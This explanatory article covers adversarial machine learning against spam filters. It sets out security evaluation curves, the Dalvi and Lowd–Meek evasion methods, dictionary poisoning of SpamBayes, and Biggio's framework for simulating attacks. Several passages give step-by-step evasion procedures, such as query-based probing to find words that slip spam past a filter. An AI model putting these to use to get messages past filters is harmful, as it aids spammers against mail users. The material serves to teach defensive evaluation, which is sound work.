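# Measuring classifier security with attacker-effort curves

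## What is an attacker-effort curve, and why is ordinary test accuracy not enough?

An attacker-effort curve, better known in research as a security evaluation curve, plots how well a classifier performs (vertical axis) against how much effort an attacker may put into defeating it (horizontal axis). A classifier here is a program that separates legitimate inputs from malicious ones, such as wanted mail from spam, ordinary network traffic from intrusions, or harmless files from malware. Effort is measured in concrete units, such as the number of words a spammer changes in a message or the share of the training data an attacker controls. The leftmost point, at zero effort, is the ordinary test score, and every point to the right shows the classifier's performance under attack. The method grew out of research on spam filters and intrusion detectors in the 2000s, and researchers now also apply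 it to malware, image and language-model classifiers.

Spam filtering shows why such a plot is useful. Suppose a filter is trained on several thousand labelled messages. When tested on messages held back from training, it catches nearly all the spam and blocks almost no wanted mail. Once the filter is in service, spammers start padding their messages with words common in ordinary correspondence. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called this a good word attack and counted it among the most common techniques of the time. The filter would still do well on the held-out messages, but the spam in them no longer resembles the spam it receives.

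### How a filter scores a message

Many of the early experiments used filters simple enough to follow by hand. The designer fixes a list of words, and each word becomes a feature: a number $x_i$ that is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. During training, a learning algorithm gives each word a weight $w_i$, generally positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of wanted mail. The filter then adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant $w_0$ called the bias:

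$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + w_0$$

This score is the discriminant function. The filter passes a message as legitimate when $g(\mathbf{x})$ is below zero and blocks it otherwise. The bias therefore works as a threshold, and lowering it lets a message look more suspicious before the filter blocks it. The classifier is linear because the score is a weighted sum.

Suppose the filter gives "cheap" a weight of 2, "watch" 1.5 and "meeting" −1.5, with a bias of −1. A message offering a cheap watch scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer writes "che4p", which is not on the word list, the score falls to 0.5 and the filter still blocks the message. If he also adds the word "meeting", the score falls to −1 and the message passes. The recipient can still read the offer after these two changes.

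A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a malicious one that it lets through. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of malicious messages caught against the share of legitimate messages blocked at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as one number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

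For spam, most of that area is beside the point. Losing a wanted message does much more harm than seeing an unwanted one, so nobody would run a filter at a setting that blocks half the real mail. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore measure only the area for false positive rates from 0 to 10 per cent:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{10\%} = \int_0^{0.1} \mathrm{TP}(\mathrm{FP})\, d\mathrm{FP}$$

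Here TP is the share of spam caught at a given false positive rate FP. The maximum AUC10% is 0.1, and random guessing gives 0.005. Multiplying AUC10% by ten gives the average share of spam caught across the range of false positive rates, so a value of 0.09 means the filter catches 90 per cent of spam on average.

A security evaluation curve is easy to confuse with a ROC curve. A ROC curve shows a classifier's performance on the same mail as the defender's threshold varies, while a security evaluation curve shows performance as the attacker's effort varies. Each point on a security evaluation curve may itself be an AUC10%.

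### The assumption behind the test score

Designers commonly use cross-validation to estimate how well a filter will perform in service. They split the labelled data into *k* parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. The average score is the estimate. It holds only under stationarity, which *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines as the assumption that future data will have the same distribution as the training set. Cross-validation cannot check this assumption, because the training and test parts of every split come from the same collection of mail.

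*Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, states that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. This assumption fails for spam. The spammer in the example misspelled "cheap" because that filter gave the word a weight of 2. If the filter had ignored "cheap", he would have left it alone and changed something else.

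Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter: people change jobs, newsletters start and stop, and new products appear. This ordinary drift breaks stationarity too, but it would happen whichever filter was running, so a designer can compare two filters fairly on the same batch of later mail. Under attack, no such shared batch exists, because attackers change their mail in response to the filter in use. Mail collected while an older filter was running mostly contains the tricks that worked against that filter.

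The test also has a different purpose. Biggio and colleagues point out that under drift, a designer wants to know how quickly the classifier recovers after a change. A security evaluation is meant to find the attacks worth countering before deployment. Drift and attacks can occur together, and their framework allows a designer to let legitimate mail drift over time and model the attack on top of the drifting data.

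Retraining on fresh data is the natural remedy for drift, but Barreno and colleagues observed that a classifier that keeps learning gives an adversary the chance to influence how its rule changes. They also noted that defenders may find gradual changes hard to detect.

### Kinds of attack

The 2006 paper also sorted attacks along three independent lines, and later work on security evaluation builds on the scheme. One line is influence: a *causative* attack alters the training data, while an *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and exploits the classifier as it stands. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, the commoner names are now poisoning and evasion. Poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the classifier learns a worse rule. Evasion means changing a malicious input at test time so that the trained classifier passes it as legitimate. (Exploratory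 attacks, strictly, also include probing a classifier merely to learn about it.)

Another line is the kind of security violation. In an integrity violation, malicious input gets through. In an availability violation, the classifier makes so many errors, typically by blocking legitimate input, that the service stops being usable. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, worked out a hypothetical spam case for each combination of influence and violation:

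| The attacker works on | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| the training data | Sends harmless messages made from the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter accepts the campaign | Sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| the trained classifier | Disguises headers or swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms | Sends spam under the victim's address, so that bounces, holiday replies and complaints bury the victim's real mail |

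The harmless messages are easy to write. A spammer can rearrange the words of a sales pitch for watches into an innocent sentence about watching what one buys, and a filter that records only which words occur treats the two the same. The hard part is making sure the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the spam campaign starts.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy violations to the scheme. These are attacks that use a classifier's responses to infer confidential information from the learning process. They noted that the 2006 version had not captured these attacks. The 2010 version included only integrity and availability violations.

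The remaining distinction is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate ones, which succeed with any of a broad class. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried both ends by poisoning SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns a spam score for every word. In their indiscriminate attack, the attacker sends emails containing an entire English dictionary. The victim's filter trains on them as spam, gives ordinary words higher spam scores, and starts to remove wanted mail. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 messages lowered accuracy so much that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on.

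The dictionary emails were so long that, at 2 per cent of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as the whole original training set. The attack therefore seems to take much more effort if we count words instead of messages. A targeted attack used 300 poisoned messages against one legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Even when the attacker could guess only 30 per cent of the words in the target, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of the 20 emails tested.

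### Reading the curve

In a hypothetical evasion attack, the attacker starts with a spam message containing ten words typical of spam. Filter A has a weight of 3 on two of these words and 0.25 on each of the other eight, while Filter B has a weight of 0.8 on all ten. Both filters have a bias of −4, so both give the message a score of 4 at zero effort.

Now suppose the spammer can misspell words. Against filter A, he misspells the two heavily weighted words, which lowers the score by 6 to −2, and the message passes. Against filter B, each misspelling lowers the score by only 0.8. Five misspellings bring it to exactly zero, but the score must be below zero to pass, so he needs six. The minimum evasion cost of this message, the least effort that gets it past the filter, is two changes for filter A and six for filter B.

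A curve does the same for a whole test set. Say two filters each catch 95 out of 100 spam messages when nobody alters them. If spammers may change up to two words per message, filter A catches 40 and filter B catches 93. If they may change up to six, filter A catches none and filter B still catches 45. These figures are also invented. Plotting the number of messages caught against the number of words spammers may change gives a security evaluation curve for each filter. The effort budget is the largest change the attacker may make at a given point on the curve, here two words or six. A designer who runs only cross-validation sees only the starting point, where both filters catch 95 messages.

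Biggio and Roli sketch curves for two classifiers. The one that scores better at zero attacker effort gets worse faster as effort increases, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the one that scored worse in ordinary testing.

Real filters with similar test scores have also differed under attack. Biggio and colleagues trained eight linear spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 by date. The filters differed in the standard method used to fit their weights (a support vector machine or logistic regression) and in the number of words they used, from 1,000 to 20,000. Without an attack they performed very similarly, so a designer choosing by test performance could have picked any of them. Because the test emails came later than the training emails, the scores already reflected any ordinary drift in between, and that drift did not make the filters' performance differ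 much either.

A simulated spammer was allowed to change up to a fixed number of words, the attack budget, in every spam message. All eight filters fell to an AUC10% of zero at budgets somewhere between 30 and 50 words, which means that no threshold with a tolerable false positive rate caught an appreciable share of the spam. But the filters declined at very different speeds, and the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words performed best at every budget. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter he was attacking, which few real spammers do, so the curves describe a bad case and are not a forecast. Constructing a curve properly includes stating such assumptions about the attacker formally and finding the best attack at each budget.

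### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Designers have mostly learned about attacks after they happen. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call this a reactive arms race. For example, a spammer finds out that the filter penalises "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. The new spam gets through until the designer has collected examples and retrained the filter. The filter then treats "che4p" as a spam word, and the spammer looks for another change. In a seminar abstract on adversarial classification, Domingos (2004) described repeated, manual and ad hoc rebuilding of the classifier as the only solution then available. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) gives the expense of gathering and labelling new data as a reason to retrain less often.

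Image spam went through several rounds of attack and defense. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both. Researchers next trained classifiers on visual features, and the volume of image spam declined, although Biggio and colleagues consider the cause debatable. Images took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send than text, which alone may have deterred many spammers. A filter can be useful even when attackers can evade it, if evasion takes them more time or resources.

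A proactive designer plays the attacker before the filter goes into service. The designer picks the most relevant threats, simulates them, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where the damage is serious, and repeats the simulation on the new design. A security evaluation curve records the damage at each level of attacker effort. Biggio and colleagues expect this process to slow each round of the arms race, because attackers must put in more time, skill and resources to find a weakness the designer has not already found. They do not expect it to end the arms race, and they concede that a simulation leaves out whatever is unknown about the adversary or changes later, as it will when attackers adapt to the strengthened filter.

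## How did spam research first put a price on evading a filter?

In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game that penalizes the spammer for every change he makes to a message and rewards him when the message gets through. Their spammer could see every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) studied a spammer who couldn't see the weights and had to send test messages to find out what the filter would accept. Biggio and Roli date the start of research on attacks against machine learning to this work.

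### The spammer's costs and gains

In the 2004 game, the filter's designer chooses a rule $C$ that gives each message a verdict, + for spam or − for legitimate. The spammer chooses a rule $A$ that turns each spam message $\mathbf{x}$ into the version he sends, $A(\mathbf{x})$. He cannot touch other people's mail, so $A$ leaves legitimate messages as they are. Averaged over all mail, the two players receive

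$$\bar U_C = \sum_{\mathbf{x},y} P(\mathbf{x},y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(\mathbf{x})),y\big) - \sum_{i\in M} V_i\Big]$$

$$\bar U_A = \sum_{\mathbf{x},y} P(\mathbf{x},y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(\mathbf{x})),y\big) - W\big(\mathbf{x},A(\mathbf{x})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the true class of the message, and $U_C$ and $U_A$ are the payoffs to the designer and the spammer for each pairing of verdict and true class. $V_i$ is the cost of measuring feature $i$, and these costs are summed over the set $M$ of features the filter uses. Looking up words in an email has almost no cost, so this term plays no part in the spam tests. $W(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')$ is the spammer's cost of changing $\mathbf{x}$ into $\mathbf{x}'$, the sum of the costs $W_i(x_i,x'_i)$ of the individual feature changes.

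Game theorists normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of rules that neither player would want to change alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they considered finding one intractable in general, so they limited the game to one move each. The designer trains an ordinary filter as if spammers never adapted, the spammer works out his best reply, and the designer adjusts the filter to that reply.

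Their ordinary filter was naive Bayes, the usual choice for spam at the time. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the words as independent of one another within each class (hence "naive"). The score is a sum of logarithms:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)} - \log t$$

A word that occurs in 10 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail adds log 10, or about 2.3. The designer's payoffs determine the threshold $t$. If a correct verdict is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10, then $t$ is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, and the filter blocks a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. Raising the penalty for blocking legitimate mail to 1,000 raises the required odds to about 500 to 1.

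For a blocked message, $g(\mathbf{x})$ is the gap the spammer has to close. Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest altered version that closes it the minimum cost camouflage, and its cost is the minimum evasion cost of the message. To find it, let $\delta_{i,x'_i}$ be 1 if the spammer changes feature $i$ to the value $x'_i$ and 0 if he does not, and let $\Delta_{i,x'_i}$ be the amount by which that change lowers the score. The spammer then solves an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

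$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i\in M}\sum_{x'_i} W_i(x_i,x'_i)\,\delta_{i,x'_i}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in M}\sum_{x'_i}\Delta_{i,x'_i}\,\delta_{i,x'_i}\ \ge\ g(\mathbf{x}),\qquad \sum_{x'_i}\delta_{i,x'_i}\le 1 \ \text{ for each } i$$

The first constraint requires the changes to close the whole gap (in this paper a score of exactly zero passes). The second stops the spammer from giving one feature two values at once.

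Suppose a blocked message scores 2.8 above the filter's cutoff and the spammer has three changes to choose from. Dropping the word "cheap" lowers the score by 3 but spoils the sales pitch, at a cost of 5. Replacing "watch" with a rarer word lowers it by 2.5 and costs 3. Adding a line about a meeting lowers it by 1 and also costs 3. Replacing "watch" lowers the score most per unit of cost, but it leaves a gap of 0.3, and closing that gap with the meeting line brings the total cost to 6. Dropping "cheap" is enough by itself and costs 5. Choosing the change with the best ratio first can therefore miss the lowest-cost camouflage, and the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly when there are thousands of words. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to a grid, as fine as they wanted, and solved the rounded problem step by step. If the spammer can only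 add words, and every word costs the same, he can minimize the cost by adding the most legitimate-looking words first.

The spammer camouflages the message only if doing so costs less than the difference between his payoff when the spam arrives and his payoff when the filter blocks it. In the example, he deletes the word "cheap" if delivery is worth 20 to him, but if it is worth 4, he sends the message unaltered and the filter blocks it. The paper's own illustration is a spammer who stops editing when the email would no longer help sell his product.

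### A filter that expects the camouflage

The designer's reply rests on the fact that the spammer's best move is predictable. For each incoming message $\mathbf{x}'$, the adjusted filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into $\mathbf{x}'$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(\mathbf{x}'\mid +) = \sum_{\mathbf{x}:\,A(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}'} P(\mathbf{x}\mid +)$$

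It uses this figure in place of the ordinary probability of seeing $\mathbf{x}'$ in spam. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same because the spammer does not alter that mail.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word he added to it, so he could add up to 20 words without a net loss. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when nobody altered them. Once the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93. But the spammer did not know that the designer had changed the filter, and he was still choosing words to beat naive Bayes.

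The figure of 93 therefore doesn't measure how much effort it takes to evade the adjusted filter. A spammer using the least effort stops changing a message as soon as it passes the old filter, so the adjusted filter rates a message as more likely to be spam only if the old filter would block it with some word removed. The formulas imply that a spammer who knew this could add a word or two more than the old filter required, and the adjusted filter would then classify the message just as naive Bayes would. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has complete knowledge and an optimal strategy but doesn't know about the adjustment. Dalvi and colleagues also considered a repeated version of the game, in which both sides keep adapting.

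In their synonym test, the spammer could only replace words already in the message with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of related words, at a cost of 1 each. Naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages and caught 73, which evidently had no set of synonyms that would get them past it for a total cost below 20. The adjusted filter missed 164. In another test, the spammer could add words, with the cost counted by the character and a limit of 200 characters. Naive Bayes missed 477 messages and the adjusted filter missed 94, close to the results for plain word insertion.

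The adjusted filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It blocked none in the word-adding test, whereas naive Bayes had blocked two. If an incoming message looks like undisguised spam that a spammer could easily have disguised, a spammer probably did not send it. This inference, too, depends on the assumption that every spammer responds to the filter in the best way available.

### Finding the price by sending test messages

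Lowd and Meek's spammer does not know the filter's weights. He has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and he can make membership queries, which means he can submit any message he likes and learn only whether the filter blocks it. He can do this against a public email service by opening an account and writing to himself. Lowd and Meek also assume that he knows which features the filter might use, which they admitted is an idealization.

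He starts from a base message $\mathbf{x}^a$, the one that makes the best sales pitch, and every departure from it costs him something:

$$a(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x^a_i\rvert$$

The number $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name would presumably cost more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter passes:

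$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{\mathbf{x}:\,c(\mathbf{x})=0} a(\mathbf{x})$$

where $c(\mathbf{x})=0$ means that the filter $c$ passes $\mathbf{x}$. This is the same quantity as the cost of the minimum cost camouflage, but with no gain to set against it, so Lowd and Meek's spammer never gives up. What they wanted to know was whether he can find a message at or near this cost in a reasonable number of queries. "Reasonable" here means polynomial: the number may grow as some fixed power of the number of features, but must not, say, double with every feature added. They named the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE.

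For a linear filter with continuous features (ones that can take any numerical value), the answer is yes, to any precision the spammer wants. The attack goes as follows:

1. Starting from the blocked message, the spammer changes one feature at a time to match the passed message. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature he changed last must carry weight.
2. He adjusts that feature until the message only just passes, then changes it by one more unit, which takes the message further into the passed side. He now has a message at a known distance from the threshold.
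3. From there he changes each other feature in turn, by growing amounts, until the verdict flips. A feature that flips it with a small change has a large weight.
4. He goes back to his base message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, as far as needed.

Changing one feature is enough because effort and score both grow in proportion to the change. The feature that changes the score most per unit of effort therefore remains the best choice however large the change.

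Words do not work like this, since a second "meeting" has no effect on a filter that records only whether the word occurs. With such yes-or-no (Boolean) features, Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the result is NP-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. The spammer can still find a message that gets through with few changes to his spam, without learning the weights. He starts with the legitimate message and lists every word in which it differs from his spam. He then tries to undo these differences one at a time, and to replace any two of them with a single new one, keeping each step that still gets through. He stops when no such step is left.

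Suppose a spam message scores 3.5, and the spammer adds four words that each lower the score by 1. The message now scores −0.5 and passes. Removing any one of these words raises the score to 0.5, and the filter blocks the message. But if he replaces two of them with one word that lowers the score by 2, the message still scores −0.5 with only three additions. A second swap like this leaves only two additions.

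When every change takes the same effort, this procedure never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If some passing message needed fewer than half as many, its most effective change would have more effect than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The spammer could then replace those two changes with that one, so the procedure would not have ended.

### The Hotmail experiment

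Lowd and Meek tried the Boolean method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 features. One was naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy filter, which is logistic regression under another name. Both had thresholds that blocked 10 per cent of the legitimate test mail, a rate the authors thought somewhat inflated by inconsistent labelling. The spammer could add or disguise words from one of three lists, at a cost of one per word. Each combination of filter and list had 1,000 runs, with these medians:

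| Words available to the spammer | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
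| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

Even in the worst run, the search changed only 1.5 times the minimum number of words, where the theory allows twice the minimum. A spammer who worked from only 1,000 words needed about nine-tenths fewer queries but had to change a few more words per message. Some runs were far above the median, however. With the dictionary list, the largest number of changed words in a naive Bayes run was 723, and the slowest run took about 6.5 million queries.

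Lowd and Meek's table also leaves out the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the filter's classification. The spammer could alter only the body of the message in this first step, so the subject line or headers may have determined the classification by themselves. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get round this by editing the subject or starting from another pair of messages, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Counting the failures as messages that never get through could only raise the medians.

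The maximum entropy filter was much easier to evade than naive Bayes, because more of its weights were large and a few well-chosen words had more effect. But in ordinary testing on the same Hotmail data, Lowd and Meek found that it missed 31 per cent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes when both blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail.

Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, and a quarter of a million test messages is a lot to send for one email. Later work cut the number needed for linear filters with continuous features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the attacker does not have to estimate the filter's weights. He keeps an upper and a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost and tests a cost in between, which becomes one of the new bounds. If the cost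 is known to lie between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds bring the bounds to within 10 per cent of each other, though each round may take many queries. The method also works on some curved boundaries, provided that either the blocked inputs or the passed ones form a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). The number of queries needed to map such a boundary fully can grow exponentially with the number of features.

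### Padding spam with ordinary words

Other experiments of the time used a simpler method, adding legitimate-looking words to spam and counting how many it took to get past the filter. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile spam filter, sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words added, according to a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). He then used the copies that got through to train a second filter, which identified the most useful words for evading the first.

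In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to a very short spam message advertising a spyware remover. They made 1,000 versions at each length, first with random dictionary words and then with common English words, and ran them through two filters. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which classifies messages as spam, legitimate or unsure, classified 16 of the 1,000 versions with 50 common words as spam and the rest as unsure. It passed 943 as legitimate with 100 common words and all of them with 200. Dictionary words were less effective, with no versions passing as legitimate at 100 words and 858 passing at 400. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, since 735 of the versions with 100 common words still passed.

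In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek asked a more general question about the Hotmail filters: how many words does a spammer need to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through? Among the methods that didn't query the filters, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Adding the most frequent words in news articles, Usenet posts and ordinary English helped, but it took more than 800 words, and usually well over 1,000. The best of these methods was to pick words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam, using public text collections for both.

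A spammer who can query the filter first finds two messages that differ by a single word, one barely blocked and the other barely passed. He then adds dictionary words to the blocked message, one at a time, and notes which ones get it through. He can stop when his list is long enough, or go on to rank the words by testing them against words typical of spam.

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
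|---|---|---|
| Public word counts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter is harder to beat than naive Bayes if the spammer can't query it, but far easier if the spammer can, because its few very large weights only help a spammer who can find them. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a setting that keeps weights smaller. The spammer then needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes.

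These counts are hard to reconcile with Wittel and Wu's, where adding 100 common words was nearly always enough to get spam past SpamBayes. The filters and training data differed, and Wittel and Wu's advertisement was so short that it contained very little text to offset the added words. A longer and more blatant message would presumably have needed more of them.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. When the spammer could add up to 100 words per message from a list of the best ones, naive Bayes blocked 87 per cent less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters returned to within 1.5 per cent of their original performance. However, the spammer kept using his old list in this test, and Lowd and Meek could only assume that designers would retrain faster than spammers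 could compile a new one.

### From the cost of a message to a curve

An attacker-effort curve needs the minimum evasion cost of every message in a test set. The early papers had most of what this requires but reported only isolated points. Dalvi and colleagues used a single gain of 20, so their word-adding test shows naive Bayes catching 387 of 481 spam messages at a budget of zero and none at a budget of 20. It doesn't show whether the filter stopped catching spam after three added words or nineteen. Lowd and Meek reported how many words it takes to get half the spam through each filter, which is one point on each filter's curve. Wittel and Wu varied the budget step by step, but for only one message and with random words instead of the most effective ones.

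The minimum evasion cost also depends on the threshold. If the designer makes the filter slightly stricter, a message that had only just passed is blocked again, and its minimum evasion cost rises. Calculating a measure such as AUC10%, which covers a range of thresholds, requires knowing how low the spammer can push the score with a given budget, and the minimum-cost message that passes does not show this. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should assume an attacker who uses his whole budget to look as legitimate as possible.

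A designer also could not safely compare figures from different papers. Biggio and colleagues later observed that most such evaluations dealt with one application, one classifier and one attack, using ad hoc procedures. Even Lowd and Meek's two 2005 papers, which used the same Hotmail data, give different figures for evading naive Bayes. *Good Word Attacks* reports 29 words added from a general list that the spammer can reuse on any message, while *Adversarial Learning* reports 23 word changes chosen for one message.

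## How is a security evaluation curve built, step by step?

To build a security evaluation curve, a designer describes the attacker, alters a set of inputs as that attacker would at each effort budget, and measures how well the classifier performs on them. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), Biggio, Fumera and Roli evaluated spam filters under attack with a method they were still developing. The framework Biggio and colleagues published in 2014 describes the whole procedure in general terms, so it applies to any classifier that separates legitimate inputs from malicious ones.

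### Describing the attacker

Biggio and colleagues assume a rational attacker, who picks the attack that best serves his goal given what he knows and what he can change. The designer therefore specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and works out his strategy from them. The designer expresses the goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize, such as the share of a spammer's mail that gets through or the number of queries someone needs to extract confidential data from a classifier.

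The rest of the description has five items of knowledge, four of capability and three of strategy. Biggio and colleagues filled them in as follows for their spam experiment:

| Part | What the designer states | Spam experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants | To get as much spam as possible past the filter |
| Knowledge | The training data | Makes no difference |
| | The features | Known |
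| | The learning algorithm and type of classifier | Known |
| | The trained parameters | Known, including every weight and the threshold |
| | Feedback, such as verdicts on test messages | Makes no difference |
| Capability | Control over training data, test data or both | Test data only |
| | Power to change the proportions of the two classes | None |
| | Which inputs of each class he controls, and how many | All the spam, no legitimate mail |
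| | Which features he can change, and how far | Any word, up to a maximum number per message |
| Strategy | Change in the proportions of the two classes | None |
| | Share of each class that he alters | All the test spam |
| | How he alters the features | He changes the words that lower the score most |

The training data and the feedback make no difference here because they could only help the spammer work out the weights, which he already knows. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic. They assume it anyway because a spammer who knows less can do no better with the same budget, so the result is a lower bound on the classifier's performance.

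The set of features the attacker can change is the item that depends most on the application. In an experiment on malicious PDF files in the same chapter, the simulated attacker could add objects to a file but not remove them, because removing an object easily corrupts the file. Some features also change together, so an attack that altered only one of them would produce an input that nobody could send.

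### Building the altered data set

Cross-validation assumes that future data will look like the data already collected. Biggio and colleagues keep this assumption for every input that the attacker leaves alone. Each input has a class $Y$ (legitimate or malicious) and features $\mathbf{X}$, and they add a marker $A$, which is true if the attacker has altered the input and false if he has not. The probability of any combination is then

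$$p(\mathbf{X},Y,A) = p(Y)\,p(A\mid Y)\,p(\mathbf{X}\mid Y,A)$$

The first factor is the share of each class in the data, and the second is the share of that class that the attacker alters. The third describes what the inputs look like, and for unaltered inputs this factor is the same as in the collected data. The training and test sets have separate versions of the formula because an attack may affect only one of them. Evasion changes only the test version, while poisoning changes the training version. In the framework's intrusion-detection example of poisoning, the effort budget is the share of the training data that the attacker injects.

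The marker matters when only some attackers adapt. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of unaltered spam and 40 per cent of spam altered at a given budget. If spammers alter 30 per cent of their messages, the filter catches 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 78.5 per cent overall. In their spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues set the altered share to 100 per cent.

The designer builds a training or test set from these probabilities one input at a time:

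1. Choose a class at random according to $p(Y)$.
2. Decide at random, according to $p(A\mid Y)$, whether the attacker has altered this input.
3. Draw the features from $p(\mathbf{X}\mid Y,A)$. If there is no formula for this distribution, pick an example at random from a stored collection of the right kind, and leave it in the collection so that it can come up again.
4. Add the input to the set with its true class as the label, and repeat until the set is large enough.

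There is no formula for altered spam, so Biggio and colleagues applied the attack to every spam email in their test data and stored the results. A designer can create these altered samples with any technique for simulating attacks, including the ad hoc ones from earlier papers. A designer who has split the data into several training and test pairs, as in cross-validation, repeats the procedure for each pair and averages the results.

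Some poisoning attacks require a different order of steps, because the best input to inject depends on what the training set already contains. For these attacks, the designer first draws all the classes and markers, then fills in the unaltered inputs, and finally creates the poisoned ones one by one.

### Finding the strongest attack at each budget

The collection of altered spam should contain the best attack the spammer can make within his budget. If he may change at most $n_{\max}$ words, he turns each message $\mathbf{x}$ into the version $\mathbf{x}'$ that solves

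$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'}\ g(\mathbf{x}') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x'_i + w_0 \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert x'_i - x_i\rvert \le n_{\max}$$

Each feature is 0 or 1, so the sum in the constraint is simply the number of changed words.

This problem is easy to solve for a linear filter because each useful change lowers the score by the absolute value of the word's weight, $\lvert w_i\rvert$, whatever else the spammer changes. For example, adding a word with a weight of −1.5 lowers the score by 1.5, and so does misspelling a word with a weight of 1.5. The spammer can make at most $n_{\max}$ changes, so he lowers the score most by choosing the useful changes with the largest $\lvert w_i\rvert$.

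The spammer goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight. He adds absent words that have negative weights, misspells words in the message that have positive weights, skips the rest, and stops after $n_{\max}$ changes. This is optimal because every change takes the same effort. When some changes take more effort than others, as they can in the 2004 game of Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, even picking the change with the most effect per unit of effort can miss the best attack.

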